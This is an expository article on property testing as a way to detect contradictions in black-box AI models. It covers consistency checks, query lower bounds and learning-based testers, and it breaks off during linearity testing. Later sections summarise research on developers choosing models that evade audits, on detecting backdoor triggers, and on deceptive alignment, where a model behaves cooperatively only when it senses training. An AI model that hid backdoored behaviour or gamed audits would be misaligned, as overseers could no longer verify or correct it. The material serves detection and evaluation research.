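# Property testing and the number of queries needed to detect inconsistency in black-box models

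## Black-box functions, queries and consistency rules

Property testing is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how few values of a very large function an algorithm must read to tell whether the function obeys a rule or is far from obeying it. The field grew out of work on checking computer programs around 1990, and much of it concerns graphs, polynomials and other mathematical objects. Its definitions also fit the problem of finding faults in an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose individual answers no person can grade.

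A model's answers can contradict each other even when nobody can check them individually. A chess engine that beats every human player estimates how the game will end from each position, and no human is good enough to judge whether those estimates are right. A model's forecasts about 2035 can't be checked until then. But if a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, a person who knows nothing about the event can see that these answers are inconsistent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

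### Rules that hold among the true answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general method on this observation. Let f be the model, a function that takes an input x and returns an answer f(x). Every input also has a true answer, which exists but which nobody knows. A consistency rule consists of two conditions that people can verify, a condition P on groups of inputs and a condition Q on groups of answers, such that whenever P holds among some inputs, Q must hold among their true answers. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

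P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If inputs satisfy P but their answers violate Q, at least one of the answers is false, because Q would hold if they were all true. We can establish this without grading any individual answer, which is also why we can't tell from the violation alone which answers are false.

The rules that the three authors wrote for forecasting questions give an idea of the range. By the negation rule, the probability that women will hold over half the seats of the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they will hold half or fewer must sum to one. By the paraphrase rule, two wordings of one question must receive the same probability; the example asks in two ways whether the Cavendish banana's share of world banana exports will drop below half by 2035. Monotonicity concerns quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed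 Mount Everest, which cannot fall from one year to a later one. Bayes' rule ties together four questions about two events A and B. Writing Pr(A | B) for the probability of A given that B happens, the answers must satisfy

Pr(A | B) · Pr(B) = Pr(B | A) · Pr(A).

A model might return Pr(A) = 0.5, Pr(B) = 0.4, Pr(B | A) = 0.6 and Pr(A | B) = 0.9. Each number looks plausible on its own, but Pr(B) × Pr(A | B) is 0.36 and Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) is 0.30, when both should equal the probability that A and B happen together.

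Numerical answers rarely match exactly, so a usable version of Q needs some tolerance. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation between 0 and 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong. For negation, the score is how far the sum of the two probabilities is from one. For Bayes' rule, it is the square root of the difference between the two products, which makes the example above a strong violation (√0.06 is about 0.24). Because of the square root, a difference of only 0.04 between the products reaches the threshold, while the negation sum has to be off by 0.2. Failure rates under different rules are therefore not on the same scale.

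The method also requires the rule to be sound, meaning that Q holds among the true answers without exception. The paper mostly uses rules this strict, which find fewer faults but ensure that each one is genuine. Soundness is least certain for paraphrases. In the banana example, one wording has "by 2035" and the other "before 2035", and a strict reading could justify slightly different probabilities. GPT-4, one of the language models tested, wrote the paraphrases, which were then filtered by hand, but the paper acknowledges that some unsound ones may remain. The method also assumes that the truth does not depend on the answer. A forecast that people act on can change the event it describes, and the framework does not cover that case as it stands.

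Passing the checks proves much less than failing them, because a useless model can satisfy all four rules. For example, a model can do so by giving 50% to every yes/no question, conditional or not, and the same quantity for every year.

### The model as a table

To count the queries needed to find a contradiction, we can treat the model as a table with one row for each possible input and the model's answer beside it. The number of rows, N, is the domain size. *TEL'M* (Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac, 2024), a methodology for testing language models, likewise treats a language model as a function from prompts to responses. Many language models choose their responses partly at random, but for now we assume each row holds one fixed answer. If inputs are lists of n yes/no features, N is 2 to the power n. Thirty features give about a billion rows, and three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The second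 table is too large to write out, so it exists only implicitly, in the program that can compute any row on demand.

A black-box function is one that a tester knows only through its answers to chosen inputs. A query is one input and the function's answer to it, or one row read from the table, and m is the number of queries. White-box access means access to the model's weights, gradients or internal activations as well as its answers.

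A check applies a consistency rule to one specific pair, triple or larger group of inputs. A negation check takes two queries and a Bayes check takes four, while the monotonicity checks in the forecasting experiments needed five, one for each of five years. The tester must be able to choose its inputs, because in all but very small domains two random prompts are almost never negations of each other, and random question-and-answer records therefore contain hardly any checks. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, makes the general point that an algorithm that receives only random rows is much weaker than one that can choose its queries, because it cannot obtain related rows.

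There are two natural ways to measure how inconsistent a table is. The violation rate, p, is the probability that a check drawn from a stated distribution fails. The distance from consistency, ε, is the smallest share of the answers we would have to change to make the function obey the rule everywhere. The two can differ greatly, even in a table of ten rows. Below are invented forecasts, from two models, of how many people (in thousands) will have climbed Everest by each year.

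| Year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20 | 13 |
| 2032 | 8 | 14 |
| 2033 | 9 | 15 |
| 2034 | 10 | 16 |
| 2035 | 11 | 17 |
| 2036 | 12 | 8 |
| 2037 | 13 | 9 |
| 2038 | 14 | 10 |
| 2039 | 15 | 11 |
| 2040 | 16 | 12 |

Suppose each check compares two neighbouring years. Model A fails one of the nine checks, between 2031 and 2032, and Model B fails one, between 2035 and 2036, so both have a violation rate of 11%. Model A can be repaired by changing one answer (the first row becomes 8), so its distance is 1/10. In Model B, every number in the upper half of the table exceeds every number in the lower half, so a consistent table cannot keep answers from both halves. Any repair has to replace all five answers in one half, which makes the distance 5/10.

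If the checks compare any two years, drawn at random from the 45 possible pairs, Model A fails 9 of them (20%) and Model B fails 25 (56%), while their distances stay the same. The violation rate depends on how the checks are drawn, and a poor method can give a low rate even when the distance is large. If Model B's table had a thousand rows with the same single drop in the middle, only one of the 999 neighbouring-year checks would fail, but the distance would still be one half. Negation checks do not overlap, so the distance is always half the violation rate. With ten rows made up of five questions and their five negations, one failing pair means a violation rate of 20% and a distance of 10%.

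Checks give an experimenter information about p, but the guarantees of property testing concern ε, so much of the mathematics in the field relates the two.

### What a tester promises

A function is ε-far if its distance from consistency is at least ε, a threshold chosen before the test. A tester is a randomized algorithm that queries the function and, with probability at least 2/3, accepts it if it is consistent and rejects it if it is ε-far. The tester's query complexity is the largest number of queries it may make, as a function of N and ε.

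An example from Goldreich shows how relaxing the question reduces the number of queries. Take a table of N yes/no answers and the property that more than half of them are "yes". An algorithm that must decide this exactly has to read a constant fraction of the table, because a single row can determine whether "yes" has a majority. A tester can read a random sample of on the order of 1/ε² rows and accept if the share of "yes" in the sample is above (1 − ε)/2. The sample size does not depend on N, so a table of a billion rows needs no more queries than a table of a million. Randomness is necessary here, because a deterministic algorithm that reads fewer than half the rows and finds only "no" cannot rule out that every unread row is a "yes".

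This tester has two-sided error, meaning that an unlucky sample can make it reject a table that has the property or accept one that is far from having it. A tester with one-sided error never rejects a function that obeys the rule. Any procedure that rejects only when a consistency check fails has one-sided error, because a consistent function passes every check. One-sided error can require many queries. For the majority property, it requires reading about half the table because, by the same reasoning as before, no smaller sample can rule the property out.

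The figure of 2/3 is arbitrary, because repeating the test improves it. Let η be the failure probability, chosen in advance, that the test misses what it should detect. With one-sided error, one runs the tester t times with fresh randomness and rejects if any run rejects. An ε-far function then escapes with probability at most (1/3)ᵗ, so seven runs bring η below one in a thousand. With two-sided error, one takes a majority vote over the runs, and the error shrinks exponentially in t but more slowly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average differs from its expected value, 125 runs suffice for the same η. In both cases the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/η.

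Testers also differ in when they choose their queries. An adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. For example, after seeing a forecast of 20,000 climbers for 2031, it might query 2032 next. A non-adaptive tester chooses all its queries before seeing any answers, so an evaluator can send them to a model in one batch. Adaptivity can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, but never more than exponentially. If each answer is yes or no, a non-adaptive tester can replace ten adaptive queries with 1,023 fixed ones, which cover every query the adaptive tester might have made. For some properties, a non-adaptive tester needs no extra queries.

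A tester may either accept or reject a function that breaks the rule but is less than ε-far from satisfying it. With ε at 1% and a table of 2³⁰ rows, a model could need corrections in five million rows and still fall in this gap. The gap makes the savings in queries possible. For example, deciding exactly whether a table holds an even number of "yes" answers requires reading every row, because changing any one row changes the verdict. But every table is within one row of having this property, so for any ε above 1/N a tester may accept any table of N rows without reading it. According to Goldreich, ignoring the gap does no harm when objects close to the property are nearly as useful as perfect ones, or when the objects that turn up in practice are either perfect or very bad. The first condition is perhaps acceptable to an evaluator who cares about a forecaster's average score, but neither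 condition is very reassuring if a single contradictory answer could do serious damage.

A tolerant tester must also accept functions that are close to consistent but not fully consistent. This leaves fewer functions on which the tester may give either answer, but it can require more queries.

### Where the definitions came from

Property testing began with work on unreliable programs. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan published a theory of program checkers. A checker treats a program as a black box and verifies whether its output on one given input is correct, with less work than any known correct program for the task would need. In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced self-testers, which verify that a program is correct on most inputs. Their test for linear functions was the first property tester, though nobody used that name yet. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan then explained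 why such tests work in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). A rule made up of small local checks is robust if every ε-far function fails at least a fixed fraction ρ of them. For a robust rule, 2/ρ random checks make a tester, since an ε-far function passes them all with probability below 0.14. The neighbouring-year checks on Model B's long table are not robust.

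Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron gave the general definition in the later 1990s, in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*. For an arbitrary property, a tester must decide whether a function has the property or is ε-far from every function that does. The paper allowed adaptive queries and two-sided error, and applied the definition to graphs. For some graph properties, its testers need a number of queries that is polynomial in 1/ε and independent of the graph's size. One such property is k-colourability, which means that the vertices can be coloured with k colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour.

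The move from programs to graphs also changed how many queries were considered acceptable. Goldreich recounts that the early work on functions hidden inside programs aimed for a number of queries polynomial in the length of one input, and hence in the logarithm of N. For a large graph stored on disk, any saving over reading all of it may be worth having, even if the test needs √N queries. An AI model belongs with the programs, because with three hundred yes/no features √N is still about 10⁴⁵.

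Property testing is easily confused with two practices in software engineering. In property-based testing, which the tool QuickCheck made popular after 2000, a programmer states a condition that should hold for every input, and the computer tries random inputs until one breaks it. Metamorphic testing compares several runs of a program when the correct outputs are not available. For example, a routine for the sine function must return the same value for x and π − x, whatever that value is. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as metamorphic testing applied where the truth is beyond human knowledge, not merely difficult to obtain. Both practices are good at finding counterexamples, but they have no notion of distance, so a run that finds none does not show how much of the function's table might be wrong. A property tester does provide a quantitative guarantee, because if the function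 is ε-far from having the property, the test rejects it with probability at least 1 − η.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* notes that its own method may need too many queries when contradictions are rare. It searched mostly by random sampling, and the contradictions it found in a superhuman chess engine were already rare. As models grow stronger, contradictions may become so rare that only a guided search will find them, and the paper leaves open whether even a guided search can find the important ones efficiently.

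## How many queries a rare violation takes to find

The simplest way to look for contradictions is to draw checks at random and run them until one fails. If the violation rate is p, a single check passes with probability 1 − p, and m independent checks all pass with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this is at most e^(−pm). To keep the chance of missing every violation at or below η, it is enough to run

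m = ln(1/η) / p

checks, and for small p hardly any fewer will do. At 95% detection, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so the evaluator needs about 3/p checks. Running only 1/p checks, enough to expect one failure on average, leaves a 37% chance of seeing none. Extra confidence is cheap compared with rarity. Going from 95% to 99.9% detection multiplies the number of checks by 2.3, whereas a violation rate a thousand times lower multiplies it by a thousand.

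Providers charge for language models by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Suppose a check takes two calls to the model, each with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. The check costs (*a* + *b*)/1,000 dollars if the provider charges *a* dollars per million input tokens and *b* dollars per million output tokens. The table below assumes illustrative prices of *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, so each check costs one cent.

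| Violation rate p | Checks for 95% detection | Cost at one cent per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | $30 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | $30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | $30 million |

Changing the assumed price multiplies every cost in the last column by the same factor. Even at a hundredth of that price, the checks in the last row would cost $300,000, and at 1,000 checks a second they would take 35 days.

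If m checks find no failures, the same formula gives an upper limit on p. By the rule of three, p is at most 3/m with 95% confidence, because at any higher p, the chance of finding no failures would be less than 5%. So 3,000 checks without a failure are strong evidence against a violation rate above 1 in 1,000, but they are compatible with a rate of 1 in 2,000, which would produce that result 22% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/m. The confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

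The rule assumes that the checks are independent draws from one distribution. If 3,000 checks come from thirty templates, those from the same template may pass or fail together, and they then provide much less information than 3,000 independent checks would. The limit also applies only to the distribution the checks came from, and the failure rate in actual use can be quite different.

### Why adaptive queries don't help

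Unlike random checking, an adaptive tester uses the answers to earlier queries to choose the next one. A short proof shows that this does not greatly reduce the number of queries needed if violations can lie anywhere.

This example uses the negation rule and a table of N rows, made up of N/2 questions and their negations. Model U answers 50% to everything, so it is consistent. Model V gives the same answers as U except in εN randomly chosen pairs, where one of the two answers, chosen by a coin flip, is 90% instead of 50%. Each altered pair sums to 140% and takes one changed answer to repair, so V's distance from consistency is exactly ε. Any given row belongs to an altered pair with probability 2ε and is the altered row of that pair half the time, so its answer in V differs from its answer in U with probability ε.

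The tester may also make random choices, but Yao's principle lets us analyse only deterministic testers. A randomized tester is a random choice among deterministic testers, one for each possible outcome of its coin flips. If it errs with probability at most 1/3 on every table, its average error is also at most 1/3 when the table is drawn at random from any distribution. At least one of the deterministic testers therefore errs at most a third of the time on that distribution. To prove that m queries are too few, we only need to find one distribution of tables on which every deterministic tester with m queries errs more than a third of the time.

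Let the mix be U with probability 1/2 and a freshly drawn V with probability 1/2. A deterministic tester always starts with the same query, and as long as every answer is 50%, each later query is also determined. It therefore follows a fixed list of m rows and can depart from it only after hitting an altered row. Each row on the list is altered with probability ε, so the list contains an altered row with probability at most mε.

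Suppose the tester rejects after m answers of 50%. Then it always rejects U, and it errs at least half the time on the mix. Suppose instead that it accepts. Then it errs whenever the table is V and the list misses every altered row, which happens with probability at least ½(1 − mε). For this to be at most 1/3, mε has to be at least 1/3, so

m ≥ 1/(3ε).

To detect a distance of one in a billion, any tester therefore needs at least 333 million queries, however cleverly it picks them.

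Random checking comes close to this limit. On Model V, the violation rate is 2ε, twice the distance, so detecting a failure with probability 2/3 takes ln 3/(2ε) checks of two queries each, or about 1.1/ε queries. No adaptive strategy can improve on this by more than a factor of about 3.3. If the tester must never reject a consistent model, it has to accept after m answers of 50%, which raises the lower bound to 2/(3ε) and narrows the gap.

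The negation rule makes the proof easy because each altered pair needs a separate repair. Under other rules, altering a random share ε of the rows can leave a table that is close to a different consistent one, so the proof is harder. *A basic lower bound for property testing* (2024) proves that for any property that some tables have and others are far from having, a tester, adaptive or not, needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/ε. The condition excludes properties such as having an even number of "yes" answers, which no table is far from having.

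According to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, adaptivity often doesn't help in property testing, and neither does two-sided error. The proof above assumes that the tester has no information about where the altered rows are. Evaluators who know where models tend to go wrong can look there first, which may work much better in practice than random sampling.

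### A single bad row

The hardest case is a model with exactly one bad row among N. Here ε is 1/N, and a list of m rows includes the bad one with probability m/N. Even a tester that may raise false alarms has to read a third of the table, and finding the row with 95% probability requires reading 95% of it. With thirty yes/no features, a third of the table is about 358 million rows. With three hundred, a computer that had made a trillion queries a second since the Big Bang would have about a 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ chance of having found the row.

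N appears in these figures only because ε is 1/N. The number of queries a tester needs must grow with 1/ε, but it doesn't have to depend on N. If we fix ε at one in a million, the lower bound is about 333,000 queries and random checking needs about 1.1 million, whether the table has a billion rows or 2³⁰⁰.

For the negation rule, the number of queries doesn't depend on N because the pairs are unrelated. This independence is harder to achieve for properties that involve the whole table, such as being a k-junta, a yes/no function that depends on at most k of its n features. A tester that looked for the relevant features one at a time would need more queries as n grew. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) describes a tester that avoids this by dividing the features at random into blocks. The number of blocks depends on k, not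 n, and is large enough that the relevant features probably all fall in different blocks. The tester then gives all the features in a block the same value, which turns the original function into one with far fewer inputs. It tests this smaller function and checks on random inputs that it agrees with the original.

Comparing the two functions takes about 1/ε inputs, and for each one the tester has to work out the values of the relevant features without knowing which features they are. Earlier testers did this separately for every input, which took extra work that grew with k. Bshouty and Haddad draw only about log₂(1/ε) inputs at random, which is about twenty when ε is one in a million. They then compare the functions on all of the roughly 1/ε inputs that they can make by adding some of these together bit by bit, modulo 2. A feature's value in a sum follows from its values in the inputs that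 were added, so the extra work is only necessary for the inputs drawn at random.

Their tester for k-juntas needs on the order of k2ᵏ + 1/ε queries; the previous best was k log k + k/ε. For k = 10 and ε at one in a million, this is about one million queries instead of ten million, ignoring constant factors. Once ε is below 1/(k2ᵏ), or about 1 in 10,000 for k = 10, the number of queries barely depends on n or k. The lower bound shows that the remaining 1/ε term is unavoidable.

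### Models from a limited class

The lower bound applies when violations could lie anywhere. But a trained model isn't an arbitrary table, and the bound may not apply if the evaluator knows something about the kind of function the model computes.

Suppose a model answers the question "Will more than 10,000 people have climbed Everest by year t?" for each of N years, and suppose we know that its answers switch at most once as t increases. The true answers can only switch from "no" to "yes", so we can check the model's consistency by querying just the first and last years. The model is inconsistent if it answers "yes" for the first and "no" for the last, and consistent otherwise. These two queries find the contradiction even if N is a billion and the model answers "yes" for every year but the last. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on N or 1/ε. Model V's violation goes undetected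 because its class allows an exception at any row, unlike the class in this example.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the usual measure of how much freedom a class allows. A class shatters a set of inputs if every pattern of yes/no answers on those inputs occurs in some function of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of functions with at most one switch has VC dimension 2, because any two years can receive all four patterns of answers, but no three years can receive "no, yes, no". The class of all yes/no tables with N rows has VC dimension N.

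A low VC dimension makes a function predictable from examples. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that, given m − 1 random examples of any function in a class, an algorithm can predict its value at a new random input with an error rate of at most VC/m. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) relies heavily on this result. For functions with at most one switch, 2,000 examples reduce the error rate to at most about one in a thousand.

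An evaluator could use such predictions as a copy of the model and run any number of consistency checks on the copy without further queries. This alone saves no queries when violations are rare, because learning a copy with error rate ε takes about VC/ε examples, more than the 1/ε that random checking needs. The copy may also be wrong in exactly the rows where the violations lie. The Everest example saved queries by choosing ones that determine the relevant facts exactly. A binary search of about thirty more queries would find the year of the switch, which determines all billion rows of the table.

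A learning algorithm can also test for the consistency rule if the class to learn is the set of functions that obey the rule. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (Bshouty, 2019) describes how. The tester runs a proper learner, which may return only functions from the class, and compares the result with the model on about 1/ε random inputs. If the model obeys the rule, the learner returns a close match. If the model is ε-far, every function in the class differs from it on at least a fraction ε of the inputs, so the comparison will probably find a difference. The tester also rejects if the learner fails or exceeds its query limit.

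An even simpler tester works when the class has a finite number s of functions. *Quantum Property Testing* gives its query count as on the order of (log s)/ε. The tester queries m random inputs and rejects if no function in the class fits all the answers. If the model is ε-far, any particular function in the class fits them all with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one of the s functions fits is at most s(1 − ε)ᵐ. This falls below 1/3 once m reaches ln(3s)/ε, which is about 15/ε queries for a class of a million functions.

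Testing by learning is worthwhile when few functions satisfy the rule, but most logical rules allow too many. With yes/no answers, for example, the negation rule leaves one free choice per pair, so 2^(N/2) functions obey it and log s is proportional to N. The formula then gives a query count larger than the number of rows in the table, while random checks would need only about 1.1/ε queries.

An evaluator may not know whether a model belongs to a limited class. Membership in a class is itself a property, so the general lower bound applies, and verifying it takes at least on the order of 1/ε queries. For example, if the Everest model could switch three times, the two queries at the ends would miss a single "no" in the middle of a long run of "yes". A theorem of Bshouty and Haddad applies to any class of k-juntas that remains the same when we rename features or fix some of their values, provided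 that a proper learner can identify its functions exactly from chosen queries. For such a class, the theorem gives a tester whose number of queries is the sum of a part that depends only on k and the learner, and a part proportional to 1/ε. An evaluator who can assume that the model belongs to the class needs only the first part.

### Models that can fit any data

Some classes of model are so rich that knowing a model's class gives the auditor no advantage. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for audits that a company may manipulate. The company first declares the class of its model, and the auditor then queries the model on a set S of inputs. Afterwards the company may replace the model with any other from the class that gives the same answers on S, since the auditor could repeat those queries. The auditor measures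 demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions, which ranges from −1 to 1. Demographic parity is an average over many answers and not a consistency rule, so only the reasoning applies to contradictions.

The auditor wants every model that agrees on S to have nearly the same parity. Godinot and colleagues measure the company's remaining freedom by the spread between the highest and lowest parity among these models, which is at most 2. If the class contains every yes/no function, they show that

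spread = 2 − (share of group 1 in S + share of group 0 in S).

The reason is much the same as in the proof with U and V. In a class of all functions, an auditor can't infer anything about the answer at one input from the answers at others. Outside S, the company can answer "yes" for everyone in one group and "no" for everyone in the other, or the reverse. An audit that covers a tenth of each group therefore leaves a spread of 1.8, regardless of which members the auditor picks or in what order, so a random sample with the same shares is as good as any adaptive strategy. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know the company's class, because that auditor has to allow for every function.

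Real models can't fit every table, and the paper also examines weaker assumptions. One toy class consists of dictionaries that store answers for a limited number of inputs and return "no" for the rest. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 queries, random sampling did as well as the best possible audit once the dictionary could store more than 70% of the inputs. A corollary covers models that can fit any answers on a limited set of inputs and still be accurate elsewhere, as large neural networks often can. Godinot and colleagues conclude from this that no audit of large production models can be more efficient than random sampling. This conclusion is less secure than the theorem for all functions, because the corollary only gives a lower bound on the spread and doesn't show that a random sample attains it.

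For practical models, they measured the richness of a class by its Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one assigns random yes/no labels to a sample of inputs, finds the function in the class that best reproduces them, and averages the best function's success over many random labellings. The paper's scale runs from 0, for a class that can do no better than chance, to 1, for a class that can reproduce every labelling. A class that scores 1 shatters every sample, and the theorem for all functions applies to it.

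The experiments used three datasets of 395, 6,172 and 22,268 records and four types of model (linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees), with 500 hyperparameter settings in total. Each audit covered a random 10% of the dataset. The spread increased with Rademacher complexity on all three datasets, and on two of them it came close to its maximum of 2. On the third dataset, on criminal reoffending, complexity never exceeded 0.2 and the effect was weaker.

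The settings that an honest company would choose were much easier to audit. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted new data best had relatively low complexity and a spread near zero. But a company that wanted to evade the audit could choose the setting that was hardest to audit, and in nearly all cases it would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. For these small models, then, whether random sampling is the best available method depends largely on the developer's good faith. Godinot and colleagues recommend that regulators get more than black-box access, or that companies supply certificates that are easy to verify.

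A model that stays fixed during and after testing is a weaker adversary than this company. The theorem still shows that, to improve on random sampling, an evaluator needs some reason to believe that answers at different inputs constrain each other.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

All the bounds so far concern an evaluator who must find a bad input. The problem is different if the input has already arrived and the evaluator only has to judge whether the model's answer to it is normal. Christiano and colleagues studied this second problem as a game about backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers.

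In their game, an attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from a class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class that differs from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must tell which pair it received. The defender knows the class, has white-box access to the function it receives, and sees random examples from the distribution.

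With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is 1 − Θ(VC · ε), or 1/2 if that is larger, where VC is the VC dimension and Θ means that the VC · ε term is correct up to a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, so rarity helps the defender here, even though it makes a violation harder to find by searching.

The defender's strategy explains why. The defender draws m − 1 random examples from the function it received, uses them to predict what the normal function f would return at the suspect input, and repeats this many times with new examples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer, it raises the alarm. When ε is small, a batch of examples will usually miss every input where f and f* differ, so the batch looks as if it came from f. The predictions are then reliable as long as m is large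 compared with the VC dimension.

In the paper's calculation, the probability of failure is about 3 · VC/m once the number of votes is large, where m is the number of examples per vote and can be no more than about 1/(5ε). With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 60,000 examples per vote, the probability is 5% for every ε below 1 in 300,000, so making the trigger even rarer doesn't require more examples. But if ε is 1 in 1,000, m can only be about 200, and the formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing.

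Unlike a searcher, the defender in this game is given the suspect input and faces a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger as well as both functions, f and f* would be interchangeable and no defence could work. The defender's task would also be much harder if it were to decide whether a model contains a backdoor without being given a particular input. Christiano and colleagues chose their version of the problem because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had already shown in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors exist when no input is given. It can be computationally infeasible for a black-box searcher to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ.

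The answer changes again when the defender's computing time is limited, because the prediction algorithm behind the theorem takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the same voting strategy gives an efficient defence. Some classes, however, have an efficient defence but no efficient learner. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers any computation of reasonable length. A polynomial-time defender with the complete description of the circuit can do hardly better than guess, while a defender with unlimited time would win almost every time when ε is small enough.

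Decision trees are a more favourable case. A decision tree tests one feature after another until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. If inputs are drawn uniformly, a random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 30 with probability 2⁻³⁰, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves it reaches depth 30 or more with probability below one in a million. If two such trees differ at the trigger but almost nowhere else, the trigger must reach a very deep leaf in at least one of them. A random trigger is unlikely to get that deep in the normal tree, so the deep leaf is probably in the other one. The defender therefore only has to run the tree once on the suspect input and check the leaf's depth. This takes no random examples, but it requires white-box access.

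Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. They note that the analogy is imperfect because in a real model the training process, not a random draw, would determine which inputs trigger the bad behaviour, so the theorem's central assumption might not hold. Defences that rely on learning have a further problem, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. They see more promise in defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the one for decision trees does, but they know of few examples.

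### Low-degree functions and transformers

Whether trained networks belong to a limited class is partly an empirical question. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) provides a little evidence for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The paper describes functions of yes/no features by their degree. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an even number of the features in some subset are "yes". The degree is the size of the largest subset in the sum.

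Degree matters here because low-degree functions can't have rare exceptions. Two different functions of degree at most d disagree on at least a 2⁻ᵈ fraction of all inputs, which is 1 in 32 for degree 5. So if a model of degree at most d differs at all from a consistent model of degree at most d, the differences are common enough to show up in a modest random sample. For two functions to differ on only one input in a million, at least one must have degree 20 or more, and for them to differ on a single input, at least one must have the full degree n.

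Lintilhac and Shaikh trained small transformers on artificial functions of known degree, with 8,192 examples each, and measured the generalization gap, which is how much worse a network does on new inputs than on its training examples. The gap grew more than proportionally with the degree, and faster for functions with more parities in the sum. This fits earlier findings, cited in the paper, that transformers tend towards low-degree functions. It is only indirect evidence that trained networks are simpler than the worst case, because the experiment measured how well the networks learned their targets, not the degree of the functions they ended up computing.

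This is weak evidence about large models. The networks in the main experiments had two layers with one attention head each, and their targets had degree 5 at most because training did not converge at higher degrees. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, can also build a high-degree function from low-degree steps. Lintilhac and Shaikh show that a transformer can compute the parity of a long input, a function of the highest possible degree, through a chain of steps that each have degree 2. Current models often reason this way, so the function from question to final answer may be complex even if each step is simple.

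An evaluator could also test a network for low degree directly. Lintilhac and Shaikh argue that property testing can estimate the degree and the number of parities efficiently, but the general lower bound still applies. A network that the tester accepts at an ε of 1% may differ from every low-degree function on almost 1% of inputs, and contradictions could lie among those inputs. The tester would need on the order of a million queries to rule out differences on more than one input in a million, about as many as a direct search for the contradictions.

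## Linearity testing and the link between failed checks and distance

The violation rate p can be low even when the distance ε is large, as with the neighbouring-year checks on Model B's thousand-row table. In the test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld designed for linear functions, however, p is at least ε, regardless of the table's size or where the wrong answers are.

### The three-point test

In the simplest setting, inputs are strings of n bits and answers are single bits. The sum x ⊕ y of two inputs is their bit-by-bit sum modulo 2, so it has a 1 exactly where x and y differ. A function f is linear if

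f(x) + f(y) = f(x ⊕ y)

for all x and y, where the sum of the answers is also modulo 2. The linear functions are the parities. Each one returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in some fixed subset are 1. In the sense of degree that Lintilhac and Shaikh use, the parity of all 300 bits of an input is as complex as a function can be, but it counts as linear here.

The test draws x and y independently and uniformly at random, queries f at x, y and x ⊕ y, and rejects if the equation fails. A linear function always passes, so the test has one-sided error.

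Suppose n is 3 and f is the parity of the first and third bits, except that its answer for 110 is wrong.

| Input | Parity of bits 1 and 3 | f |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 |

The check with x = 100 and y = 010 fails, because f(100) + f(010) is 1 and f(110) is 0. Of the 64 possible pairs, 18 fail: six with x = 110, six with y = 110 and six with x ⊕ y = 110. A few checks that involve the wrong row still pass. With x = 110 and y = 000, for example, the wrong answer appears on both sides of the equation. The violation rate is 18/64, or 28%, but the distance is 1/8, or 12.5%, because changing one of the eight answers repairs the table.

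### Why the violation rate is at least the distance

Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* (1996) that p ≥ ε for every function from bit strings to single bits. Their proof uses Fourier analysis, which here means describing a function by how closely it matches each parity.

Writing answers as signs simplifies the analysis. Let h(x) be +1 if f(x) is 0 and −1 if f(x) is 1. For any subset S of the bits, let S(x) be +1 if an even number of the bits in S are 1, and −1 otherwise. Adding bits modulo 2 becomes multiplying signs, so a check passes exactly when h(x) · h(y) · h(x ⊕ y) = 1, and every parity satisfies S(x ⊕ y) = S(x) · S(y).

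The Fourier coefficient of f at S is

c(S) = the average of h(x) · S(x) over all inputs x.

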